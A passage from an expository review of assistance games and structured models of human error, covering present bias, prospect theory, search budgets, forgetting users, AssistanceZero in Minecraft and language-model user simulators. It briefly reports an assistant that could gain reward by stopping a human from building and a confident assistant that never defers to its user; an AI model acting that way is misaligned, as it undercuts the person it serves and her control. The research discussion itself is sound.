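The same paper models present bias, the tendency to overvalue whatever is available now. Hyperbolic discounting, a standard formula for this bias, divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures the strength of the bias. If k = 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which she values at $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because she values them at $3.44 and $3.23. When day 30 comes, she switches to preferring the $100.

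Evans and colleagues define the value of an action seen from d steps away as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

where U is the undiscounted reward and a′ is the action she expects to take next. She always acts with d = 0. A naive person expects her later self to weigh things as she does now, so she predicts a′ using the delay d + 1. A sophisticated person predicts it with a delay of 0, because she knows that temptation will be immediate by then.

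Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to her and a meal at the vegetarian cafe 11, and k is 1. On the direct route, the doughnut shop is two steps away and the cafe is three. At the start, the doughnut's discounted value is 6/3 = 2 and the cafe's is 11/4 = 2.75, so the naive person sets off for the cafe. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth its full 6 and the cafe 11/2 = 5.5, so she goes in. The sophisticated person knows at the start that the direct route would end in a doughnut, worth 2 to her then. She takes a four-step detour that avoids the shop, because it gets her to the cafe, worth 11/5 = 2.2.

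The true values are 11 and 6 throughout. An assistant that explains her behaviour as noise around those values will conclude that she likes doughnuts better once it has seen her choose them enough times.

To test the model, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret walks like these. In one experiment, a walker had chosen the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, whereas a version without present bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 human judges, 54% said the cafe, but this is weak evidence because the margin of error, 7 percentage points, includes an even split. Another experiment gave a stronger result. In it, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of her route. Both experiments measure how people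 explain a cartoon walker's behavior, so they do not show that real walkers discount this way.

A planner needs more than one extra alpha-vector here because the human values the same future reward differently depending on how far away it is. Over ten rounds, the last round needs ten sets of perceived values, one for each round from which she might evaluate it. The round before needs nine, and so on, for a total of 55. A fixed false belief needs only ten sets. A cruder model of present bias, which shrinks all later rewards by a single factor, needs at most one extra vector per plan.

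The planner also has to decide which of her evaluations counts. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted rewards as her real preferences, but a user standing at the shop door may disagree.

### Odds that feel different

A Q-value is an average, so it does not measure risk. A person choosing between certain rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 takes the 0.9. If the 0.9 is instead a 90% chance of 1, she may well prefer the certain 0.8, although the Q-values haven't changed.

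Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known model of such choices. In this theory, the value of a gamble is Σ w(p) · u(x), where u measures each outcome x as a gain or loss from a reference point, with losses counting for more than gains, and w distorts the probabilities. In one of their survey questions, 80% of respondents chose 3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000. In another, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, even though the only change from the first question was that both probabilities were divided by four.

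According to the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992, people treat a 90% chance of a gain as about 71% and a 10% chance as about 19%. If u is the size of the gain, the human values a 90% chance of 1 at about 0.71, so she is too cautious and prefers a certain 0.8. She values a 10% chance of 1 at about 0.19, so she is too bold and prefers it to a certain 0.12, and no value of β produces either pattern.

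The extra computation and memory the planner needs depend on when the human judges the risk. If she evaluates one round at a time and treats everything afterwards as a fixed amount, the planner needs only one perceived alpha-vector per plan. If she cares about the distribution of the final total, the planner has to store that whole distribution. With ten rounds that each earn 0 or 1, there are eleven possible totals, so each entry of the vector becomes eleven probabilities. If her reference point moves during the game, for example because she gets used to recent gains, the planner has to track that too.

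### People who stop thinking early

So far she has evaluated every option, though wrongly, but people often don't evaluate them all. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give the example of someone in a maze who prefers the orange star to the blue one and goes to it when the route is easy to find. When the route is harder to find but not longer, she settles for the blue star. Boltzmann choice can't explain the switch because it depends only on how good each option is, not on how hard that is to work out.

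In their model she runs a search procedure for n steps and acts on what it has found by then. An observer doesn't know n, so the predicted probability of an action is an average over possible budgets:

P(a | s) = Σ_n P(n) · π(a | s, n)

Many procedures improve their answer step by step, so a 20-step run also produces the answers for 1 to 19 steps. With such a procedure, the observer can try every budget n in a single run at the largest budget, instead of running the procedure once for each n.

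Jacob and colleagues first tested their budget model on simulated maze walkers that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. It recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the walkers' next moves, compared with 20% for a fitted Boltzmann model. A large gap was expected, because the simulated walkers followed the rule the model assumes. The gap nearly disappeared on human chess games, where the budget model predicted about 44.2% of moves. A model that used the same search but varied how far players trusted it over their first instinct predicted 43.8%, and plain imitation of human moves predicted 42.1%.

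The inferred budgets rose with a chess player's rating and with the time allowed per move. In a game where a speaker describes one of three colours to a listener, the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. A budget of zero fitted the weakest speakers, meaning that they described the colour without considering how the listener might interpret the description. A mixture of budgets fitted stronger speakers. This difference is close to the one between a literal and a pedagogic human, which suggests that real users include both.

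*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) models people who plan a little, act, and plan again. The planner searches forward from the current state and is more likely to explore states with a low estimated cost f, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where γ here measures the randomness of the search. After exploring a random number of states, 38 on average with the settings in the paper's main experiments, it stops and commits to a partial plan. It makes a new plan only when the old one runs out or something unexpected happens.

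Such a planner can fail permanently. In one puzzle, each key opens only one door. The player wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door, and uses her only key on the first door because that brings her closer. She is then stuck, but an observer who knows how people plan can still tell which gem she wanted.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method generates many possible combinations of goal and plan, extends each one only when its plan runs out, and drops those that fail to match the player's actions. In the key puzzle this took 0.86 seconds per step on average, against 154 seconds for a Boltzmann method that first had to solve the puzzle for every goal. In a pilot with eight people, the method's estimates of the player's goal had a correlation of 0.89 with human guesses. The correlation for the Boltzmann method was 0.51, even with advance access to the states the player would visit. It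 continued to favour the wrong gem after the player had turned round, because random noise makes undoing one's own steps fairly likely. When five people played two of the games themselves, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method ranked the true goal first three quarters of the way through in 79% of key puzzles, which had three possible goals, and in 73% of word puzzles, which had five.

The inference above is about someone acting alone. In an assistance game, the planner would also have to track the plan she has committed to, because she will follow it for a while whatever the assistant does. With four actions and three-step plans, there are 4³ = 64 possible plans for each combination of world state and θ.

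### A user who forgets

Memory is even harder to express as a function of true Q-values, because what a person remembers can change while everything else stays the same. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, November 2025) models a user whose memory can change in this way. Kwon and colleagues had earlier modelled users who had a wrong picture of their surroundings but remembered everything they had seen.

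The user in the new model cannot see the whole state of the world, so she relies on what she has observed. Write h̃ for her memory of past observations and actions, and δ for her rate of forgetting. (Zhu and colleagues call it θ, which here already means the reward parameter.) At each step:

1. Her memory changes at random: h̃_t ~ f_δ(h̃_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1}), where o_t is her new observation and a_{t−1} her last action.
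2. She forms a belief b̃_t about the world by applying Bayes' rule to everything she now remembers, as if it were accurate.
3. She picks an action with probability proportional to exp(τ · Q(b̃_t, a; δ)), where τ plays the role of β.

In the second step, the user recomputes her belief from her whole remembered history after each observation, whereas a normal Bayesian keeps only her latest belief and updates it. She has to start over because an old memory may have changed since she last used it, which would change everything she concluded from it.

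The test is a T-shaped maze in which an object in the bottom room, such as a ball, indicates which arm at the top is correct. The human has to look at the object, walk up the corridor and turn towards the matching one. The correct arm earns a reward of up to 1, which shrinks the longer she takes, and the wrong arm earns nothing. At every step, each of her stored sightings of the object is erased with probability δ.

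Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy for each of eleven values of δ. With perfect memory, the user takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the right arm. At δ = 0.4, she stays to look several times, which helps because she has only a 22% chance of remembering a single sighting for three steps, but a 52% chance of remembering at least one of three equally old sightings for that long. At δ = 0.7, she sets off, forgets, and goes back to check. At δ = 1, she guesses without looking. She therefore knows how forgetful she is and plans for it, although she never doubts a memory she still has.

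To help her, an observer must infer both δ and what she currently remembers. The exact calculation grows as |S|^t × t! after t steps, which is about 4 × 10¹⁹ for 20 states and ten steps. Zhu and colleagues approximate it with a nested particle filter, which represents a probability distribution by a set of weighted guesses. Each guess at δ has its own set of guesses at her memory. At every step, the filter decays each guessed memory, computes the belief it would give her, and raises the weight of guesses that made her actual move likely. With eleven values of δ and, say, 100 memories for each, ten steps take on the order of 220,000 operations.

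The method worked well on simulated users, where the error in the estimate of δ fell by 90% within 45 steps and averaged 0.009 after 100. In one run where the true value was 0.4, the filter took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because users with either value behave alike much of the time. The method became slower and less accurate when τ was 10. The reason is unclear, because the main text defines τ so that a higher value makes choices less random, while the appendix describes the reverse.

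They then gave the user an assistant that could do nothing, remind her of something she had seen, or tell her what to do next. Reminders carried a small penalty and advice a larger one. The user always believed reminders, but took advice only when she was unsure of her own choice. The assistant learned to leave users with δ of 0.3 or less mostly alone. It gave more reminders and advice to moderately forgetful users, usually just before the turn. For users with δ of 0.9 or more, it relied on direct advice, since they would forget a reminder at once. No setting of β would lead an assistant to give these different kinds of help, because reminders don't help someone whose errors come only from noise.

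This differs from an assistance game in two large ways. The assistant knows from the start which arm is right, so the hidden quantity is the user's memory rather than her reward. The user also ignores the assistant when she plans, because Zhu and colleagues trained her policies without one. A person who came to trust the reminders would stop walking back to check. To predict that, a planner would have to recompute her policy for every assistant plan it considers. The 2018 update removed this circularity for a human who sees everything. All the users were also simulated, and they forgot by the same rule that the assistant assumed.

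### A user who does not know yet

The models discussed so far assume that the human knows what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) drops that assumption. In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm, the robot pulls either that arm or a different one, and only the human sees the reward.

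If the human already knew the best arm and only sometimes suggested the wrong one, the robot could easily help her by pulling whichever arm she had suggested most often. For two arms that differ by 1 in average reward and a human who suggests the better one 73% of the time, the robot's total expected loss is less than 9 by Chan and colleagues' bound, however long the game lasts. But when a player has to learn the rewards, her expected loss keeps growing with the logarithm of time, even if she learns as well as anyone can.

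The same robot can do lasting damage to someone who is still learning. Suppose she knows that her usual restaurant is worth 0.5 a visit, but doesn't know that a new one is worth 1 on 80% of visits and 0 on the rest. She tries the new place once. There is a 20% chance that it disappoints her, and if it does, she suggests the usual one from then on. The robot infers from her suggestions that the usual one is better, and each further suggestion strengthens that inference. The pair then loses an average of 0.3 on every visit. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a human who always picks what has done best so far is paired with a robot that treats her as noisily optimal. A robot that models her as learning can send her back to the new restaurant now and then. They prove that if she suggests the option with the best record more often than any other, some robot of this kind makes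 the share of bad choices approach zero over time.

Humans who learn better aren't always easier for the robot to help. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1 and the human follows a crude rule of suggesting the last arm again if it gave 1 and switching if it gave 0. Alone, she would keep making a fixed share of bad choices. But the robot can infer the last reward exactly from her suggestion, so it can run the best known bandit strategy on her behalf.

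This error disrupts the planner most, because the 2018 update relies on her knowing θ. If she doesn't, her expectations depend on her experience, so the planner has to keep a belief about both that experience and θ. For example, if she has pulled each of two arms five times, and each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1, she may have seen 0 to 5 wins on each arm, which makes 36 possible combinations of win counts.

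### Two values and no exchange rate

Perhaps the most basic assumption is that a single number can represent how much the human values each option. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon consider someone with several values and no fixed rate of exchange between them. One of their examples is an employee who handles refunds and cares about both the company's money and its returns policy. If one option is better for the company's money and another is better for the policy, she may be unable to rank them, in which case her preferences are incomplete.

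What happens if someone makes her choose anyway? They suppose that she gives the first value a weight w and the second 1 − w, and that w varies a little each time. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between options x and y on the two values, and w has mean t and standard deviation τ, then

P(she picks x) ≈ Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ · |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take t = 0.55 and τ = 0.11. If x is better by 1 on the first value and worse by 1 on the second, its weighted advantage is 0.1 and she picks it about 67% of the time. If x is better by 0.1 on both, its advantage is again 0.1, but now she picks it every time. She has made no mistake in either case, yet an observer who assumes a single utility will see a person whose noise comes and goes.

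Benavoli and colleagues then ask when an assistant would let such a person overrule it. In their one-round game, she first sends the assistant a set of her past choices. The assistant can then carry out a new proposal, keep things as they are, or defer and let her decide. Deferring is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, but if she errs, an assistant that is certain of her utility never defers. Suppose it is sure that the proposal is better by 1, and she judges each option with a standard error of 1. She would accept the proposal only 76% of the time, so deferring lowers her expected utility by 0.24 compared with carrying it out. In 1,000 simulated games in which the human sent 30 noisy choices, an assistant that kept only a best estimate of her utility never deferred, while those that tracked their uncertainty often did.

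Forced choices therefore make a rational person look error-prone, which gives a confident assistant a reason to overrule her. The proposed remedy is to let her say that two options are incomparable, and to have the assistant learn a separate utility for each of her values. The result for rational humans then holds again, in the sense that no other action does better on all of her values than deferring to her.

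That claim is weaker than it sounds, because when options trade one value against another, few options beat another on every value, so acting without asking may be just as acceptable by this standard. The problem is also worst for an assistant that is certain, whereas assistance games start with an uncertain one. For an uncertain assistant, the paper finds that whether deferring is best depends on the numbers. The point about data collection holds up better, because if people can only answer "x" or "y", no later analysis can fully separate their mistakes from their dilemmas.

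Over many rounds, a planner could give each plan one alpha-vector for each of the human's two values and compute her choice probabilities from both vectors. To identify a single best plan, it would then have to fix a weight between the values, which would decide a tradeoff she had left open.

### The cost of hidden variables

In a kitchen with 20 visible states and two dishes, each alpha-vector has 40 entries. If the human may be right or wrong about the switches, the number doubles to 80. Adding five possible levels of effort raises it to 400, and allowing her to have between 0 and 10 surviving memories of what is in the fridge raises it to 4,400.

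Longer vectors give each plan more chances to be best at some belief, so the solver prunes fewer plans, although the number it can form stays the same. Point-based methods also need more sampled beliefs to cover the possibilities.

Adding beliefs to the model increases computation the most, because beliefs are continuous. If the planner rounds the human's probabilities to the nearest tenth, she can hold 11 different beliefs about two possibilities, 286 about four and 92,378 about ten. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac already consider planning for a pedagogic human too slow to do while the assistant is running, even though the human in their model has no false beliefs and forgets nothing. Researchers are still working on how to assist people with limited rationality, and *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) cites the search-budget, replanning and memory models together. So far, though,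 researchers have mostly used the structured models to infer what someone wants or remembers, with the human's policy fixed in advance.

The table gives the cost of adding each model to the 2018 update. The multipliers come from the small examples above.

| Human model | Extra cost | What remains exact |
|---|---|---|
| Known false belief about how the world works | One perceived alpha-vector per plan | The value of each plan; the best plan only if the solver discards almost nothing |
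| Present bias | One perceived vector per delay (55 over ten rounds) | The same |
| Distorted risk | One perceived vector, or a full distribution of totals (11 probabilities per entry) | The same |
| Limited planning | Hidden budget and current plan (64 times the states) | Belief updates for a few budgets and short plans; otherwise sampling |
| Fading memory | Hidden memory and forgetting rate (121 times the states, for up to ten surviving memories and eleven rates) | Belief updates for short histories; otherwise particle filters |
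| Still learning what she wants | Hidden record of past rewards (36 times the states after ten pulls) | Belief updates, but alpha-vectors no longer give her Q-values directly |
| Incomplete preferences | One alpha-vector per value | The set of plans that no other plan beats on every value, but no single best plan |

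## Human models learned from data, and planning at scale

The models in the previous section are based on a theory of why people err. Another approach is to fit a human policy to recordings of what people do, hold it fixed, and look for the assistant's best response. A fixed policy doesn't change with the assistant's plan, so the game becomes an ordinary POMDP. It is usually still far too large to solve exactly, but approximate single-agent methods can be used.

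### Building from a hidden blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues took this approach in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. The reward parameter θ is a complete house. The human sees it as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant can't see it. At each step, a player can move, place a block, break a block or wait. A block action that brings the grid closer to the blueprint gives both players a reward of 1, and one that takes it further away gives them a reward of −1. There are about 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals.

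They first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if high rewards tend to follow them. The human was a fixed program that imitated recorded players. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it places are wrong, and an assistant that gets 30% of them right loses 0.4 reward per block on average. The quickest way to improve is to stop building, but then it gets no practice at guessing the house. The shared reward also depends on the human's moves, which adds noise to the assistant's training signal.

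Two changes to the training helped a little. One rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed, and the other gave it an extra signal for choosing the right block type. With both changes, the assistant built 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the first change could be dangerous, because the assistant may earn more reward by stopping the human from placing blocks.

### Four predictions and a search

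Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the house separately from learning how to act on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero's search needs to know what each move leads to and what it earns. In an assistance game, the first depends on the human's next action and the second on θ, so AssistanceZero has to predict both. Its network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

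- the policy head gives a probability for each assistant action;
- the value head estimates the total reward still to come;
- the reward head gives, for each cell of the grid, a probability for each block type in the finished house;
- the human-action head gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

The search works like POMCP, except that it uses the network's predictions instead of an exact simulator. In each simulated run, the policy head guides the search towards promising assistant actions, and the human-action head predicts the human's actions. The search estimates each reward by averaging over the network's prediction of the house. When a run reaches a new position, the value head estimates the remaining reward, whereas POMCP would estimate it by continuing the run with random actions.

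After each batch of games, training moves the policy head towards the actions the search ranked highest and the value head towards the rewards that followed. The other two heads learn from the true blueprint and the human's actual moves, which are available because the games are simulated.

The reward head makes the belief manageable by outputting ten numbers for each of 1,100 cells, or 11,000 in all, instead of a probability for each of 10^400 houses. However, it treats the cells separately. If a wall is equally likely to be all wood or all stone, the head gives each block even odds and cannot represent that the blocks must match. Separate probabilities are still enough to estimate the reward for the next block, because the total reward is a sum over blocks. Once the human places a stone, the network can use the new history to predict stone for the whole wall.

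Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 games with houses that were not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well with search turned off during the test, so its lead over PPO comes from better training rather than extra computation while it helps. In a separate comparison, a version without memory made no net contribution, because the assistant learns about the house from the human's past actions.

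### Eight models of a builder

These results are for a single human model, and an assistant is only useful if it also works with people. To find the best human model for training the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant. They then compared eight human models.

Two of the models maximise reward. One is trained with AlphaZero, and the other with PPO and some added randomness, which makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational. Three use behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, which predicts a player's next action from the current situation. One of these learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from both. The last three each combine one of the imitation models with planning, using a method called piKL.

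The comparison measures each model's cross-entropy and how fast it builds alone. Cross-entropy is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took, so lower is better. The table shows the two reward-maximising models and the imitation and piKL models trained on all the recordings.

| Model | Cross-entropy on solo play | Built after 5 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
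|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models predict people very badly. With natural logarithms, a model that gave equal probability to each of the game's more than 20,000 actions would score about 10, so the PPO model does worse than guessing at random. The imitation model's score of 1.89 means it typically gave 15% probability to the action the person took.

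But the imitation model builds too slowly, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to compounding errors. Once the model misplaces a block, it is in a situation that no recorded player was in, so its next prediction is less reliable and its errors accumulate.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL to get play that is both strong and human-like. Let τ(a) be the probability that the imitation model gives to action a. In its simplest form, piKL looks for choice probabilities π that maximise the expected Q-value minus λ times the KL divergence of π from τ, a measure of how far π strays from imitation. The solution is

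π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

If τ is the same for every action, piKL reduces to the Boltzmann-rational human model with β = 1/λ. In general, piKL is Boltzmann choice with people's habits as the prior.

Suppose the imitation model expects a player to place the right block 30% of the time, place a wrong one 10% of the time and walk around 60% of the time, and the Q-values of these actions are 1, −1 and 0. With λ = 1, piKL changes these probabilities to about 56%, 3% and 41%. The player still walks around often but makes far fewer mistakes. A Boltzmann human with β = 1 would walk around only 24% of the time.

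The Minecraft version approximates this trade-off with a tree search guided by the imitation model, and one setting of the search plays the role of λ. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a value that made the model build about as fast as people do. With a value closer to pure imitation, the model predicted solo play slightly better (a cross-entropy of 1.91) but built only 36% of the house in five minutes.

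With a single value of λ, every modeled player has the same skill. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) instead uses a range of values to represent weaker and stronger players, then trains one partner to play with all of them. The partner's own policy also has to stay close to the imitation model so that it keeps to human conventions. In the red and blue button game from the first section, such a partner would use recordings to learn that people press blue for blue. This is a practical way to relax the condition that the two players coordinate beforehand, provided people already share a convention.

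Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested it with all eight to see which model produces the best assistant. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst. However, all the partners were programs, and three were piKL models themselves, which somewhat favours the piKL assistants.

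### Sixteen people and three assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues then ran a study with 16 people, using the AssistanceZero assistant trained with the piKL model that had learned from all the recordings. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human, and with an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned assistant had first learned to predict, without seeing the blueprint, how people build, and then to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games.

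Participants rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others like them.

The study is good evidence that the whole method works with people, at least in this game. It is weaker evidence about the human model, because nobody played with an assistant trained on a reward-maximising or purely imitative human model. The fine-tuned assistant also had only nine games of expert help to learn from, and might have done better with more.

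### What a fixed human leaves out

This approach gives up any guarantee of optimality. AssistanceZero runs 100 simulations per move in training, too few to cover thousands of possible actions, and no theorem bounds how far its policy is from the best response.

The second is a human who adapts to the assistant. When the piKL model plans, it assumes that the other player will do nothing, so its planning never favours placing a block in order to inform the assistant. Any teaching has to come from the imitation part, which learned it from nine games with a human helper. On assisted play, the imitation model trained on assisted games did only slightly better than the one trained on solo games, with a cross-entropy of 2.06 against 2.15. Perhaps people hardly change how they build when they have help, or perhaps nine games are too few to show the change. In either case, the recordings predate the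 new assistant, and people who used it for months might learn to build in ways that guide it.

The formal model also leaves the assistant's belief out of the human's policy. Laidlaw and colleagues write that policy as a function of the state and θ alone, and cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. But the result they cite also lets the policy depend on the assistant's belief, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write that the best human strategy generally does. In the kitchen, for example, wasting a turn to signal that the human wants a sandwich is worthwhile only while the assistant is unsure which dish she wants.

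The Minecraft imitation models are less restricted than the formula because they also use earlier moves. Doing so reduced cross-entropy on solo play from 2.13 to 1.89. Those games had no assistant, so the gain must come from information in a player's past moves about her own plans, skill or habits.

### People with habits

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, had already built habits into a model that needs no recordings of human behavior. In their example, someone can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is best, but she has taken A four days in a row. If the goal is known, a Boltzmann model still predicts B for the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as an independent random draw.

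Their alternative applies the Boltzmann rule to whole policies instead of single choices:

p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. A person draws one policy and keeps it, so her past actions are evidence about her future ones. Take a simplified case with two routes, in which everyone has a usual route and takes it on 90% of days. Suppose the model starts with a 27% probability that her usual route is A. It then predicts A for the first day with probability 32%. After she has taken A once, the prediction rises to 72%, and after four days it is 90%.

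The set of all policies is too large to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a random vector into a policy. They trained it to produce policies that get high reward and differ from one another. They then simulated thousands of games with these policies and trained a second network to predict the next action from the earlier ones.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. A Boltzmann-rational model predicted the players' actions no better than chance in any of the three kitchens. After observing each person for less than three minutes, the new model did almost as well as one trained on recordings of other players. Assistants trained with the new model also scored higher than those trained with the Boltzmann model, though their partner in this test was a program that imitated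 human players. Giving these assistants a memory made little difference, even though they need one to adapt to a partner's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that assistants with memory may be harder to train.

The model still assumes that people are close to optimal, and in these tests it was given the reward. In an assistance game, the habit would be a second hidden variable alongside θ. Someone may keep taking route A out of habit or because she likes the bakery on the way.

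### One model for many experiments

Both approaches so far need a new model for each task, while Centaur is an attempt at a general model. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained Centaur to predict only the words that recorded participants' responses, not the experimenters' instructions.

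For participants left out of its training data, Centaur's average −log(p) was 0.44, which means it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%. The typical probability was 57% for existing cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of task, and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people better than Llama did in a logical reasoning test, a kind of task that Centaur's training data did not include.

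A planner has to simulate a person over many steps, so it needs more than good predictions of the next choice. The Minecraft imitation models went wrong in these longer simulations. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on them by feeding its own choices back into it. In a task with two slot machines, it won 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. In another task, it reproduced the mix of learning styles found among participants, not just the average one.

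Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts behaviour well but raises theoretical objections to treating this as evidence that it works as the mind does. An assistant can use accurate predictions however the model produces them. However, the assistant also changes the situations that people face, and a model that is right for the wrong reasons may fail in the new situations. None of the tests described here includes an assistant that learns from the participant's choices.

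A further obstacle is the compute needed to use a language model with 70 billion parameters as the human model. Training AssistanceZero took about 8.2 million game steps, and the human model has to choose an action at each one. The search would not add to this compute, since it uses the human-action head instead of the human model.

### Language models as stand-in users

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying their method to chatbots. The actions would be messages, θ would be a description of what the user wants done, and a language model would simulate the user.

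*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar setup. A simulated user knows the exact task but starts with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", and reveals more as the conversation goes on. The assistant decides when it has heard enough to start work. After each turn, it also ranks 15 possible tasks. When the requests were at their vaguest, 14 language models ranked the right task first only 22% to 32% of the time on average, depending on the type of task. Training one small model against the simulated user raised its score on shopping tasks from 15% to 24%.

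To check the simulator, Dai and colleagues replaced it with real people in the shopping task. The assistants found the right product 40.9% of the time with people and 42.0% with the simulator. But these people already knew what they wanted, so the check didn't cover the vague requests that the assistants found hardest. A different way of simulating how a user's request develops also changed the scores noticeably.

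Other comparisons are less encouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at once, tolerated the agent's errors and never became truly frustrated. An assistant trained with such users gains little from learning to ask questions. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that they missed some common behaviours of real users and produced others that real users did not show. Combining two simulators with different strengths narrowed the gap between simulated and real behaviour.

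Assistants can also be trained without a simulated user. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used existing data to train coding assistants that maximise a person's ability to bring about the changes she wants, and that hand over control at important decisions. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time.

### Do language models expect too much of people?

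A simulated user could also be too rational. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict which of two gambles people would choose, in nearly 10,000 problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, while people's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that strategy. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to people's choices when it was asked to predict what monkeys would choose.

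Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, inferring what someone likes from her choice. GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, because people also interpret others as if they were rational. This weakens some of the evidence in the previous section, where researchers tested inference methods by comparing them with human judges, because a method that agrees with the judges may share their mistake.

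These language models date from 2024, and later results are more mixed. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), simulated participants in business experiments showed the same biases as people, but their decisions were closer to optimal on average. Bini and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

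The models also make errors that people don't. According to *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), they treat likely events as even likelier than they are, which is the opposite of the curve Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that, in tasks where the player learns from experience, the models' overall choices looked human but came from a strong tendency to follow the most recent outcomes.

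Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found a similar mismatch in 12 recent models that chose between a standard and a premium product. Like people, all 12 chose the premium product more often when the prompt described the purchase as a treat or an upgrade than when it described the purchase as routine. The theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues tested attributes this to a shift of attention from price to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed that shift in full, and neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made the behaviour more human.

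A designer therefore can't make a language model behave like a real user just by adding noise to its choices. For example, a shopping assistant might have to predict how a price rise will affect someone upgrading her kettle, compared with someone replacing a broken one. Sun and colleagues tested ten models on this kind of contrast, and none shifted its sensitivity to price and quality as the theory predicts people would.

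## Whether behaviour can reveal both values and errors

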